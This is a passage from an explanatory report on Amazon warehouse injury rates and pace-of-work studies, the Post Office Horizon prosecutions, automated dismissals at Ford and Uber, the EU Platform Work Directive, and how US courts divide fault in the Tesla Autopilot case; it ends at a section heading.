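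Software also compares each worker with others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5 percent may face discipline, and repeated warnings end in dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that this is very rare. In 2020 the software flagged these workers only if they were also working at half the expected rate or less. At several warehouses, junior managers have to coach the slowest workers, and one manager said her bosses judged her by the results.

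Very little of this is AI. A scanner counts items, a clock measures the gaps between them, and a program ranks the totals. One of the tools workers gave the committee was a spreadsheet. Some of the most advanced technology in the building may be protecting workers' backs. Software directs people to store and pick items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which Amazon says reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent. The company also has robotic arms that use computer vision to sort and lift packages. The robots that carry shelves, however, do affect the pace, because the next shelf often arrives as soon as the worker has finished with the last.

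Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. It says it bases expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority are already doing. This rules out targets that nobody could reach, but the baseline includes people who skip safety steps to save time. If most packers lift heavy boxes alone, their speed becomes the standard for a packer who waits for help.

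### Which warehouses to compare

US employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid, and the government publishes the figures for each warehouse. The committee calculated Amazon's injury rate from these records and compared it with the official average for warehouses with at least 1,000 workers, the comparison Amazon prefers.

| **Recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers** | **Amazon's warehouses** | **All large warehouses, including Amazon's** |
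|---|---|---|
| **2019** | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| **2020** | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| **2021** | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| **2022** | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| **2023** | 6.54 | 5.4 |

The 2023 average for warehouses of all sizes was 4.8. Committee staff think this is the fair comparison because only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses had 1,000 or more workers. Amazon replies that the buildings in its comparison average 1,400 employees. Both figures can be right. If they cover the same buildings, more than half of Amazon's warehouse workers must be in the large ones, which supports Amazon's choice of comparison because injury rates are per worker.

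The committee's better objection is that Amazon employs nearly 80 percent of the people who work in large warehouses, so when it compares itself with the industry average, it is mostly comparing itself with itself. If four-fifths of the workers in a category have an injury rate of 6 and the rest have a rate of 3, the average is 5.4. The dominant firm then appears to be only 11 percent above average, though its rate is double everyone else's. When committee staff took Amazon out of the industry figures, they found that its rate was nearly twice that of other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

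Amazon told The Nation (2024) that the industry average is inaccurate because competitors report their injuries under different codes. That could distort the comparison, though nobody can tell by how much without the competitors' figures. Amazon also points to its courier and express delivery operations, which had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023 against an industry average of 9.7. This is a real success, but it doesn't help explain the injury rate in Amazon's warehouses.

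The trend in injuries at Amazon depends heavily on the starting year. Amazon reports a fall of 28 percent from 2019 to 2023, but 2019 was an unusually bad year, 24 percent worse than 2017. Measured from 2017, the fall is about 10 percent. *Same Day Injury*, by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, measures from around the time of the company's 2021 safety pledge and finds a fall of less than 2 percent. That starting point is unfavorable to Amazon, because injuries had already dropped sharply in 2020.

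Amazon also reports a 75 percent fall between 2019 and 2023 in injuries that keep people off work. The Nation notes that this leaves out injuries after which the company moves workers to lighter duties. Amazon had 5.1 such injuries per 100 employees, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. Light duty may be good for someone who wants to keep earning, but it can reduce missed days without reducing injuries.

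More recent figures are somewhat better. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) found that Amazon's rate of serious injuries in 2024 was still nearly twice that of its warehouse peers. Amazon reports that recordable injuries in its US warehouses fell by 16 percent in 2025, to 39 percent below 2019, which would put the rate at about 5.5 per 100 workers. The rate of injuries that keep people off work did not change that year.

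Amazon argues that this record proves the committee wrong, because deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. It attributes the speed to storing products closer to customers and cutting out steps. That explains the faster deliveries well, but it also means that delivery times are a poor measure of how fast a picker has to move.

### Project Soteria

In the first months of the Covid pandemic, injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40 percent below 2019 levels. Amazon had stopped monitoring work rates, paused discipline for slow work and offered unlimited unpaid time off. In 2020 it set up Project Soteria to find out which changes had caused the drop. The team analysed 42 variables over 28 weeks for about 423,000 employees.

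The factors most strongly linked to injury included the number of orders at a site, items handled per hour and the total weight lifted. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for slowness. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal caused the increase. It also found that each extra 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent.

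These results have weaknesses. The pandemic changed many things at once, and Austin Nichols, an Amazon economist, later testified that the team had failed to control for other factors. People may get warnings because they are already hurt and have slowed down. Workers with plenty of leave may also recover from a sore back at home and never report it. The yearly figures are also inconclusive. Injuries rose in 2021, after Amazon resumed disciplining workers for slowness, as Soteria's findings would predict, but they fell in 2022 and 2023 with the discipline still in place.

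The team recommended keeping the pause in discipline and giving workers more time off. Senior managers declined and asked for proposals that would make the work safer without slowing it down or delaying deliveries. The team then studied what it called the "injury-productivity trade-off". It calculated, for example, that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without more injuries, but only with full staffing and over seven times as much unpaid time off. The committee found no sign that Amazon tried this.

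In October 2020 Amazon adopted one of the team's ideas and began flagging the slowest 3 percent of workers instead of the slowest 5 percent, but it later went back to 5. In 2021 a Washington warehouse tried moving pickers to another task for at least a quarter of each shift. Strains and similar injuries fell by half. Picking slowed at first from 300 items an hour to 260, before rising above 300. Amazon says it has since introduced some job rotation, but the committee could not connect this to the trial.

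Amazon calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and says it never used the paper. The Senate HELP Committee answers that the expert criticism came two years after managers turned down the first proposals, and that the documents from 2020 give productivity as the reason. The Committee seems right on the available evidence. Some precautions cost more than the injuries they prevent, so productivity can be a respectable reason to reject them, but nobody has published figures showing that this was true of these proposals.

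### Project Elderwand

A second study, Project Elderwand, examined back injuries among pickers in robotics warehouses. Around 2021 its team concluded that a picker should handle no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker handled 2,398, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. The team proposed that the software stop assigning work to anyone going too fast, to make them rest.

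The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of strains by 19.1 percent. Picks would fall by the same percentage, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. But the team also reported that every extra 100 items raises the risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent, which implies that the limit would reduce it by only 3 or 4 percent. The committee report includes both estimates but doesn't mention how much they differ.

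Amazon says its small trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. The team had warned that the trial would be too small to measure any effect on injuries and meant it to test whether the intervention disrupted operations. An Amazon witness later attributed the failure to the software, which could not enforce the limit on picks. This suggests that the tool didn't work, but it doesn't show whether fewer picks would mean fewer back injuries. Amazon could also have tested a lower expected rate, which requires no new software.

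### The frailty hypothesis

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf reached a worker. Amazon's head of workplace safety asked another internal team, Core AI, for an independent analysis. Core AI, a team of economists, engineers and applied scientists, produced a statistical study of injuries.

Core AI found that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slower workers might have less "intrinsic skill" and more "frailty", which it defined as a person's "intrinsic likelihood of injury". It advised against the trial of slower shelves, and Amazon dropped it.

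The hypothesis is reasonable, since people differ in strength, age, experience and previous injuries. But Core AI acknowledged serious gaps in its data. It knew how fast people worked but not how fast managers expected them to work, so it could not tell whether high targets made people rush. It also could not follow one worker over time, so someone slowed by an injury could look like a slow worker who was prone to injury. For example, a picker in Pennsylvania told committee staff that he managed 212 items an hour before he hurt his shoulder and 55 afterwards.

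Even a perfect comparison of fast and slow workers would not show how slowing everyone down would affect injuries. In this invented example, 100 sturdy and 100 frail workers spend a year at the usual pace, then a year in which the shelves move more slowly.

| | **Injuries at the usual pace** | **Injuries with slower shelves** |
|---|---|---|
| **Sturdy workers** | 5 (at 250 items an hour) | 3 (at 200) |
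| **Frail workers** | 10 (at 125 items an hour) | 6 (at 100) |

The faster workers have half as many injuries as the slower ones, much as Core AI found, but slowing the shelves prevents 40 percent of injuries in both groups. Frailty and pace both matter here, and a study that used only the first column would miss the effect of pace.

To separate the effect of pace from that of workers' frailty, Amazon would need to follow the same people at different speeds, with records of their targets, their earlier injuries and the dates they slowed down. Better still, it could slow the shelves at randomly chosen stations and leave the others unchanged. If frailty were the whole explanation, injuries would be equally common at the slowed and unchanged stations. The trial that Core AI advised against could have provided much of this evidence.

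Outsiders have only rough evidence of whether the pace of work or workers' frailty causes the injuries. The Strategic Organizing Center found that injuries rose by as much as 59 percent during busy periods in 2023, which suggests that pace matters, since workers don't become frailer at those times. But busy periods also bring longer hours and new recruits, who are more likely to get hurt. Frailty alone also can't easily explain why Amazon's injury rate is nearly twice that of other warehouses, unless Amazon hires much frailer people.

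The frailty hypothesis, even if true, would not clear Amazon of responsibility. Nobody is to blame for having a weak back, and a firm that knows some of its workers are easily hurt has more reason to adapt the job. Amazon's own handbook defines ergonomics as "fitting the task to the human". Evidence that a faster pace causes injuries would not be enough to show that Amazon is at fault either, because almost any physical work is safer when people do it more slowly. The firm's responsibility depends on how much harm the extra speed causes, what managers knew about it and what slowing down would cost.

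Core AI's alternative was to hold short safety meetings for new workers every two weeks instead of once a month, covering lifting technique, stretching and healthy snacks. William Ryan distrusted this kind of remedy, but Amazon concluded from a trial that the more frequent meetings reduced strains, and the committee seems too quick to call them superficial. Workers made the more serious complaint that they could not lift as the videos show and still make their rate.

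### Regulators and the pace of work

Washington State's Department of Labor and Industries made that complaint central to its case. In 2021 and 2022 it cited Amazon four times over warehouses in DuPont and Kent and a delivery station in Sumner. The Kent Reporter lists the remedies the department suggested for Kent, including adjustable platforms, powered equipment for heavy pallets and a safe pace for each process. The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says* describes a further citation about Sumner, in which the department said the pace made it "impractical for workers to follow Amazon's safety training".

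Amazon appealed, and also argued in federal court that having to fix the hazards before the appeal was over denied it due process. According to GlobeSt's *Federal Court Rules Amazon Can't Delay Warehouse Safety Upgrade* (2023), a judge rejected this argument in March 2023, partly because Amazon had not told its workers about the appeal.

Amazon did much better on the main question. In July 2024 Stephen Pfeifer, a judge at the state's appeals board, dismissed all four citations. Amazon said in Insurance Journal (2024) that he held the state had too little evidence that the pace was hazardous. A retail trade association reported in *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024) that he also found the company's safety programmes robust and saw no substantial link between high injury rates and particular jobs. According to The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in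 WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), the board upheld the dismissal that October, and the department planned to take the case to superior court.

This is the strongest evidence on Amazon's side. Pfeifer heard weeks of testimony from workers and ergonomists, including criticism of Soteria, and both sides could question the witnesses. The Senate staff had no such process. But the state had to prove that the pace was dangerous, so its failure to do that doesn't show the pace was safe.

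Federal inspectors face a similar difficulty because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for repetitive work. It has to rely on an employer's general duty to keep a workplace free of serious recognised hazards. In December 2024, days after the Senate report, OSHA settled ten such cases with Amazon. The company paid $145,000 and agreed to ergonomic measures across its US warehouses, and OSHA withdrew nine of the ten citations. In August 2026 the agency extended its programme of warehouse inspections for five years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026).

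### What a quota law lets a worker prove

Several states now regulate the pace more directly. California's law, in force since January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota and the penalty for missing it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. A worker who thinks her quota does so can request the last 90 days of her own speed data. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. New York, Minnesota and Washington have similar laws. The Senate HELP Committee recommended a federal version, but Congress did not pass it.

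An injured worker can use records of her work pace to support a workers' compensation claim. She doesn't have to show that Amazon was at fault, but she does have to connect the injury to her job. An insurer may say that her back was already weak, but a record of 2,400 picks a shift makes the job a more plausible cause. Many states also compensate workers when the job makes an existing weakness worse.

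The records can also show whether she had time to follow the safety rules. Suppose the invented packer's quota is 120 boxes an hour, an ordinary box takes 28 seconds to pack, and a heavy box takes 90 seconds because she has to fetch a partner. If ten of the 120 boxes are heavy, she would need more than 66 minutes to meet the hourly quota and follow the lifting rule, so the firm can't say that she had time to wait for help. If only two are heavy, she would need about 58 minutes, and the firm can reasonably say that she did have time.

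Such laws work less well when there is no fixed quota. In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and evaluated workers against their peers. A worker who has to stay out of the slowest 5 percent cannot know in advance how fast to work, because that depends on how fast everyone else works that week.

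She also cannot learn from her own speed data how many colleagues working at the same pace got hurt. To find out, she would need to match the site's injury records, which are public, to particular jobs and speeds, and generally only the employer can do that. Official investigators can demand more information, and Open Society Foundations reports that union members at a New York warehouse have won a state investigation.

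## Automated accusations and dismissals: who has to prove what

A worker who wants to challenge her quota needs data that her employer holds. A worker whom software has flagged for stealing also needs her employer's data, and she may already have lost her job.

The burden of proof is the duty to convince whoever decides a dispute. It falls on the prosecutor in criminal trials and on the person suing in most civil claims. Lawyers distinguish it from the evidential burden, a smaller duty to produce enough evidence to put a point in dispute. An accused person may formally have nothing to prove and still lose because she can't get evidence that would make a court doubt the machine.

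Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without proving they did anything wrong, although union contracts usually require a good reason. When software flags an employee, a manager may simply ask her to explain. The log or video that would clear her belongs to the firm or its vendor, so she can offer little except a denial, which a guilty employee could also give.

A flag from theft-detection software is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose workers at a large plant make 100,000 honest purchases a year at self-service kiosks and steal 200 times. The software catches 90 percent of the thefts and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the honest purchases. It will flag 180 thefts and 500 honest purchases, so nearly three-quarters of its accusations are false. If someone checks each flag against the payment records and clears 98 percent of the honest purchases but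 none of the thefts, 10 false accusations remain, and about 95 percent of the remaining accusations are true. At five minutes per flag, the checking takes about 57 hours a year.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-known precedent involved Horizon, an ordinary accounting system with no AI. Fujitsu supplied the software, and the British Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most local branches, used it to record sales and cash. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the missing money and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

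Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms, recommended repealing this rule in 1997. It thought compliance was becoming impractical as systems grew more complicated, and that most computer errors were either obvious or due to bad data entry. After Parliament repealed the rule, courts applied an older presumption that a machine works properly unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

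In principle, a defendant could overcome the presumption by producing some real evidence of a fault, and the prosecution would then have to prove that Horizon was reliable. But a sub-postmaster saw only the shortfall on her screen, while Fujitsu had the detailed records. The Post Office's helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. The presumption also made the records harder to get, because a request for the fault history of a computer that is presumed to be working looks speculative.

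Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in autumn 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more Horizon data. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a bug that had put the accounts of about 60 branches out of balance. The bug affected a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so it can't explain her shortfall, but knowing about it would have given the jury a reason to doubt the system.

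The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, for about £26,000. In 2007 a judge held that Castleton had the burden of proving the branch's accounts wrong because he had signed them off. He had no lawyer at the trial and lost. Legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

Some sub-postmasters signed accounts they knew were inaccurate. Jo Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. She chose to sign, but that was a poor basis for a criminal record. If she had refused, she could not have opened the branch for the next accounting period, and the Post Office would still have demanded the money.

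In 2019, after 555 sub-postmasters sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal reviewed 42 convictions and quashed 39, including Misra's and Hamilton's. It upheld the other three because Horizon evidence had not been essential to them. The court said the Post Office had in effect sought to "reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

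The presumption was still in force after the convictions were overturned, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice was asking for evidence on whether to replace it. Returning to the pre-2000 rule might not help much, because courts had made that rule easy to satisfy. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the tills were working. Abolishing all trust in computer records would cause other problems, since courts rely on them for evidence such as breath tests and bank statements. A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall has suggested a middle course, in which whoever relies on a system must first disclose its known faults, error logs and security standards. If nothing in them is troubling, the court can accept the record. This would have helped Misra a great deal, and it would take little extra work where a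 firm already keeps proper logs.

### The $1.95 cookie

Kurt Kromm, an electrician, had worked at Ford's truck plant in Louisville, Kentucky, for 11 years when the company fired him in May 2026 for allegedly stealing a cookie. On 12 November he sued Ford and Aramark, the catering company that runs the plant's self-checkout kiosks. Howard (2026) describes his complaint from the court records in *Alleged cookie thief sues Ford, Aramark for defamation*.

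Kromm, who is diabetic, says his blood sugar dropped during a night shift and he bought the cookie with his debit card. According to the complaint, Aramark's AI software watches transactions at the kiosk for theft, and Aramark told Ford, without checking its own payment records, that the payment had failed. Ford's disciplinary report stated that he "will be Discharged for Theft", and security staff walked him out in front of his co-workers. About a week later he sent Ford a screenshot of the charge, which Ford rejected as insufficient. He then supplied a notarised bank statement. Ford settled his union grievance only after Aramark confirmed the charge, weeks later.

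Vending Times' *Former Ford worker in kiosk fiasco considers legal action* (2026) reports that the kiosk showed a red light and that Kromm turned down Ford's offer to return and found another job. Bureau of AI's *Ford and Aramark sued by ex-worker alleging Aramark's AI checkout surveillance falsely*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, adds details from the New York Post, including a decision by Kentucky's unemployment office.

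| **Statement** | **Status** |
|---|---|
| Kromm's card paid $1.95 at 3:38 a.m. on 9 May | Bank record |
| The dismissal "was not the result of misconduct" | Finding by the unemployment office |
| Ford offered him his job with full back pay and seniority | Reported by several outlets |
| AI software raised the alarm, and Aramark did not verify it | Allegation |
| Both firms had known for years that the kiosks gave false alarms | Allegation |
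| Ford had fired five other workers under the same policy | Allegation |
| Ford and Aramark defamed him | Allegation for the court to decide |

Aramark told Howard that it does not comment on pending litigation, and Ford said it was reviewing the complaint. In June, a Ford spokesperson had declined to discuss individual cases but said the company sometimes looks into things, realises it could have handled them differently and tries to put them right.

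The AI may not have made the mistake. The kiosk may have shown a failed payment when the payment had gone through, and the software may then have correctly detected someone leaving after a red light. In that case an ordinary payment fault caused the false accusation, much as in the Horizon cases, and a better camera system would not have prevented it. Checking the payment records would have prevented the accusation whichever component failed. Ford might say that it was entitled to rely on a contractor's report. That is a fair answer for the first few days, but a weak one after Kromm sent the screenshot, because Ford could have asked Aramark to look up a single transaction.

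Kromm is suing for defamation rather than wrongful dismissal, which affects what he has to prove. American courts traditionally presume that a damaging accusation is false and make the accuser prove it true, although the Constitution reverses this for many matters of public concern. This is presumably why Kromm stresses in his complaint that Kentucky's highest court treats an employer's accusation of theft as a private matter. Employers usually have a qualified privilege to share honest suspicions with people who need to know, so Kromm may have to show that the firms abused it. Repeating an accusation without checking the obvious record, or never correcting it, might count as abuse. According to the complaint, nobody has told the people who heard the accusation that it was false.

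Kromm had a union, a bank statement and a transaction that a computer had recorded to the second, but a worker whom software accuses of "suspicious behaviour" or low effort has no equivalent of a bank record to check the accusation against.

### When a human review is real

European law deals more directly with decisions made by software. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. A firm can try to escape these rules by having an employee approve what the software recommends, so that the decision is not solely automated.

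In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had dismissed several drivers for suspected fraud. It argued that these were human decisions because specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court asked whether the review was meaningful, which requires that the reviewer consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Uber had not shown what qualifications its reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before dismissing them. The court concluded that the human involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

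Uber thus had to show that the review was real. It knew who its reviewers were and what they had looked at, while a driver outside the company could not have proved that the review was not real. In the Ola case, the court applied the same rules to fraud scores and to profiles that influenced which drivers got work. It also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding any useful explanation. Six months later, a lower court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two drivers and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

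By this test, Kromm's dismissal would not have been a properly human decision if none of the many people involved looked at the payment record. That part of the test also protects reviewers, who can otherwise be blamed for a decision they had no means of checking. The United States has no general equivalent, though Colorado has passed legislation requiring notice and review of some automated decisions.

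The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in August 2026 after taking up a related complaint. The complaint came from a French human rights group that represented more than 170 drivers in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French privacy regulator. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings.

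IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) describes the fine as a penalty "for letting software fire drivers". Uber rejects that description. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's position that suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that drivers could dispute a decision. Even a short suspension, however, leaves a driver with no income from the app. Uber plans to appeal and calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Comparing the fine with that number is misleading because the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022 and includes temporary suspensions, and the authority based the amount on Uber's turnover.

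Mistakes of this kind don't seem to be rare. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they had later been cleared. The figures are self-reported, and Human Rights Watch campaigns for these workers. More than half of the deactivated workers did not report being cleared, and some of them presumably did break the rules. But an employer whose managers had to reverse almost half of their dismissals would want to know what the managers were doing wrong.

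### The Platform Work Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It would cover a food courier but not the warehouse packer. As a directive, it sets out what EU member states must achieve and leaves them to write the national laws.

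The directive first requires the law to presume that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls her work, whatever her contract calls her. She has to establish those facts, and the platform can then rebut the presumption only by proving that she is not an employee. Each country keeps its own definition of employment, so two couriers doing identical work in different countries could be classified differently. The presumption need not apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings.

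Employment status also affects how a worker can contest an accusation. In many European countries an employer must justify a dismissal, whereas a self-employed courier may have to sue for breach of a contract that the platform wrote. The directive mostly gives a worker suspended for alleged fraud better means of contesting the charge, but does not itself make the platform prove it. Most of these rights also apply to self-employed workers.

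| **When** | **What the platform owes the worker** |
|---|---|
| **By the first working day** | A plain account of the systems that affect her, including the main factors in their decisions and how much each one counts |
| **When it restricts, suspends or closes her account** | A decision by a human being, with written reasons by the day it takes effect |
| **When she asks for an explanation** | An answer without undue delay, and a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss it |
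| **Within two weeks of a request for review** | A precise written reply |
| **If the decision infringed her rights** | Correction within two weeks of the decision, or compensation if correction is impossible |

The last two deadlines can conflict. A courier who asks for a review ten days after her suspension may wait until day 24 for a reply, but the platform should have corrected any infringement by day 14. National legislators will need to resolve this. The rights to explanation and review don't extend to some self-employed people who sell directly to consumers through a platform. An earlier EU regulation covers them instead.

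Under the directive, courts must be able to order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential evidence if the courts protect it. A sub-postmaster with a similar right could have asked for Horizon's fault records without first proving a fault. If a worker establishes facts suggesting that a platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason. Platforms must also employ enough competent people to oversee their systems, and let those people override automated decisions without fear of dismissal or discipline.

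### The platforms' objections

Fraud is the platforms' strongest argument for automation. Sterling reports that Uber's systems looked for drivers who took needless detours to raise fares, or who accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. Passengers pay more because of the detours and are left waiting when drivers don't complete trips. Human review will sometimes delay action against a fraudulent driver, and telling drivers which factors count towards a fraud finding will help some of them avoid detection.

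The directive, however, requires a human decision, not a hearing before every suspension, and a reviewer on duty could make that decision in minutes if the evidence is clear. Platforms themselves have not always been strict about fraud. Researchers writing for Social Europe found evidence that a delivery company in Spain condoned the use of rented accounts, which let undocumented migrants work under other people's names.

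Review also costs money. Suppose a platform suspends 50,000 accounts a year and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time employees. If each employee costs €50,000 a year, the platform pays €500,000, or €10 per suspension. A driver who earns €100 a day and is wrongly suspended for three days loses €300. On these figures, review is worth its cost if it prevents one such suspension in every 30 cases. A small platform would find it harder to keep a qualified reviewer available at night, and might reasonably share one with other firms.

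The argument about flexibility concerns employment status. Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, quotes Uber as wanting national laws that give workers protection "while maintaining the independence they prefer". Many drivers value choosing when to log in. Employment does not legally rule this out, but a platform that owes a minimum wage for every hour has a reason to limit how many people log in when demand is low. This is a fair objection to a broad presumption of employment. But a self-employed driver can be falsely accused as easily as an employee, so the objection does not affect whether a person should read the file before suspending someone.

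### Four countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian article based on EUobserver reporting. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the directive's requirements. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

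Some 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take governments to court. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) reports union warnings that some countries plan to weaken existing protections.

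Spain's experience suggests that passing a law is not enough. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a courier for the delivery company Glovo was an employee, and a 2021 statute extended that status to food couriers generally. EUobserver reports that Glovo continued to use self-employed riders. The researchers in Social Europe concluded that the delivery company they studied had changed its operations to evade the law and had faced no penalties a year after the law took effect. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Glovo announced in December 2024 that it would start employing its couriers.

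Until Germany passes its own law, a driver in Berlin generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform, because directives bind governments. The GDPR applies directly, so she can demand an explanation and challenge a purely automated suspension. She can also cite the Amsterdam rulings, although German judges don't have to follow them. But to get an employee's protection against dismissal, she must first prove that she is an employee.

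## How courts divide fault when an AI system is involved

Someone who proves that an AI system harmed her still has to find out who will pay. If several people were careless, perhaps including her, a court divides the fault among them in percentages. State rules then determine how much money she can recover, and they differ so much that the same injury and the same percentages can bring her $90,000 in one state and nothing in another.

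The rules for dividing fault matter to an injured employee mainly when she sues the vendor, because workers' compensation usually bars a suit against her employer. A contractor, customer or passer-by can sue either the vendor or the employer.

### The victim's own share

In *Nga Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975), California's highest court abandoned contributory negligence, under which a victim who was at all at fault could recover nothing. The court replaced it with comparative negligence, also called comparative fault, which Justice Sullivan thought more logical and more just. Under this rule, a victim who is 30 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $70,000. A few states, including Maryland, still apply contributory negligence.

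Most states reduce a victim's compensation by her share of the fault. If that share reaches a threshold, which is 50 percent in some states and 51 percent in others, she gets nothing. Where the threshold is 50 percent, a victim with $100,000 in losses recovers $51,000 if she is 49 percent at fault and nothing if she is 50 percent at fault.

A recent case against Tesla shows how much damages can depend on who is suing. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Angulo and Benavides's family won damages because neither victim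 was at fault. Most fatal Autopilot crashes, however, have killed the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that if McGee had been the injured person, the same percentages would have left him with nothing in most states.

### Dividing the bill between defendants

Other rules determine what each defendant owes. Under several liability ("several" here means "separate"), each defendant pays only its own share. Florida generally follows this rule, so Tesla owed 33 percent of the victims' losses. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and aren't calculated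 from the fault percentages.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The trial judge rejected its arguments in February 2026. The insurance argument doesn't fit the compensatory damages, because Tesla owed nothing for McGee's 67 percent share of the fault. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

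Tesla's complaint would have more force under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect everything she is owed from any one of the defendants at fault. The Supreme Court of California kept this rule in 1978, three years after it adopted comparative negligence, and saw no contradiction between the two. A defendant whose carelessness was a proximate cause of an indivisible injury is liable for all of it. The percentages compare how badly the parties behaved, not how much of the injury each one caused.

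Under joint and several liability, a defendant who pays more than its share can usually try to recover the excess from the others. The choice between this rule and several liability therefore matters most when one wrongdoer has no money or can't be found. The other defendants bear that wrongdoer's share under joint and several liability, while the victim bears it under several liability.

Some states compromise here too. Texas makes a defendant liable for everything only if it bears more than half the fault, and Pennsylvania generally sets the threshold at 60 percent. Another approach divides the share a defendant cannot pay among everyone else at fault, including the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 California case in which an injured driver was 20 percent at fault, one defendant was 10 percent at fault, and another defendant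 was insolvent. The driver absorbed two-thirds of the insolvent defendant's share, and the solvent defendant paid the other third.

### When the employer answers for the employee

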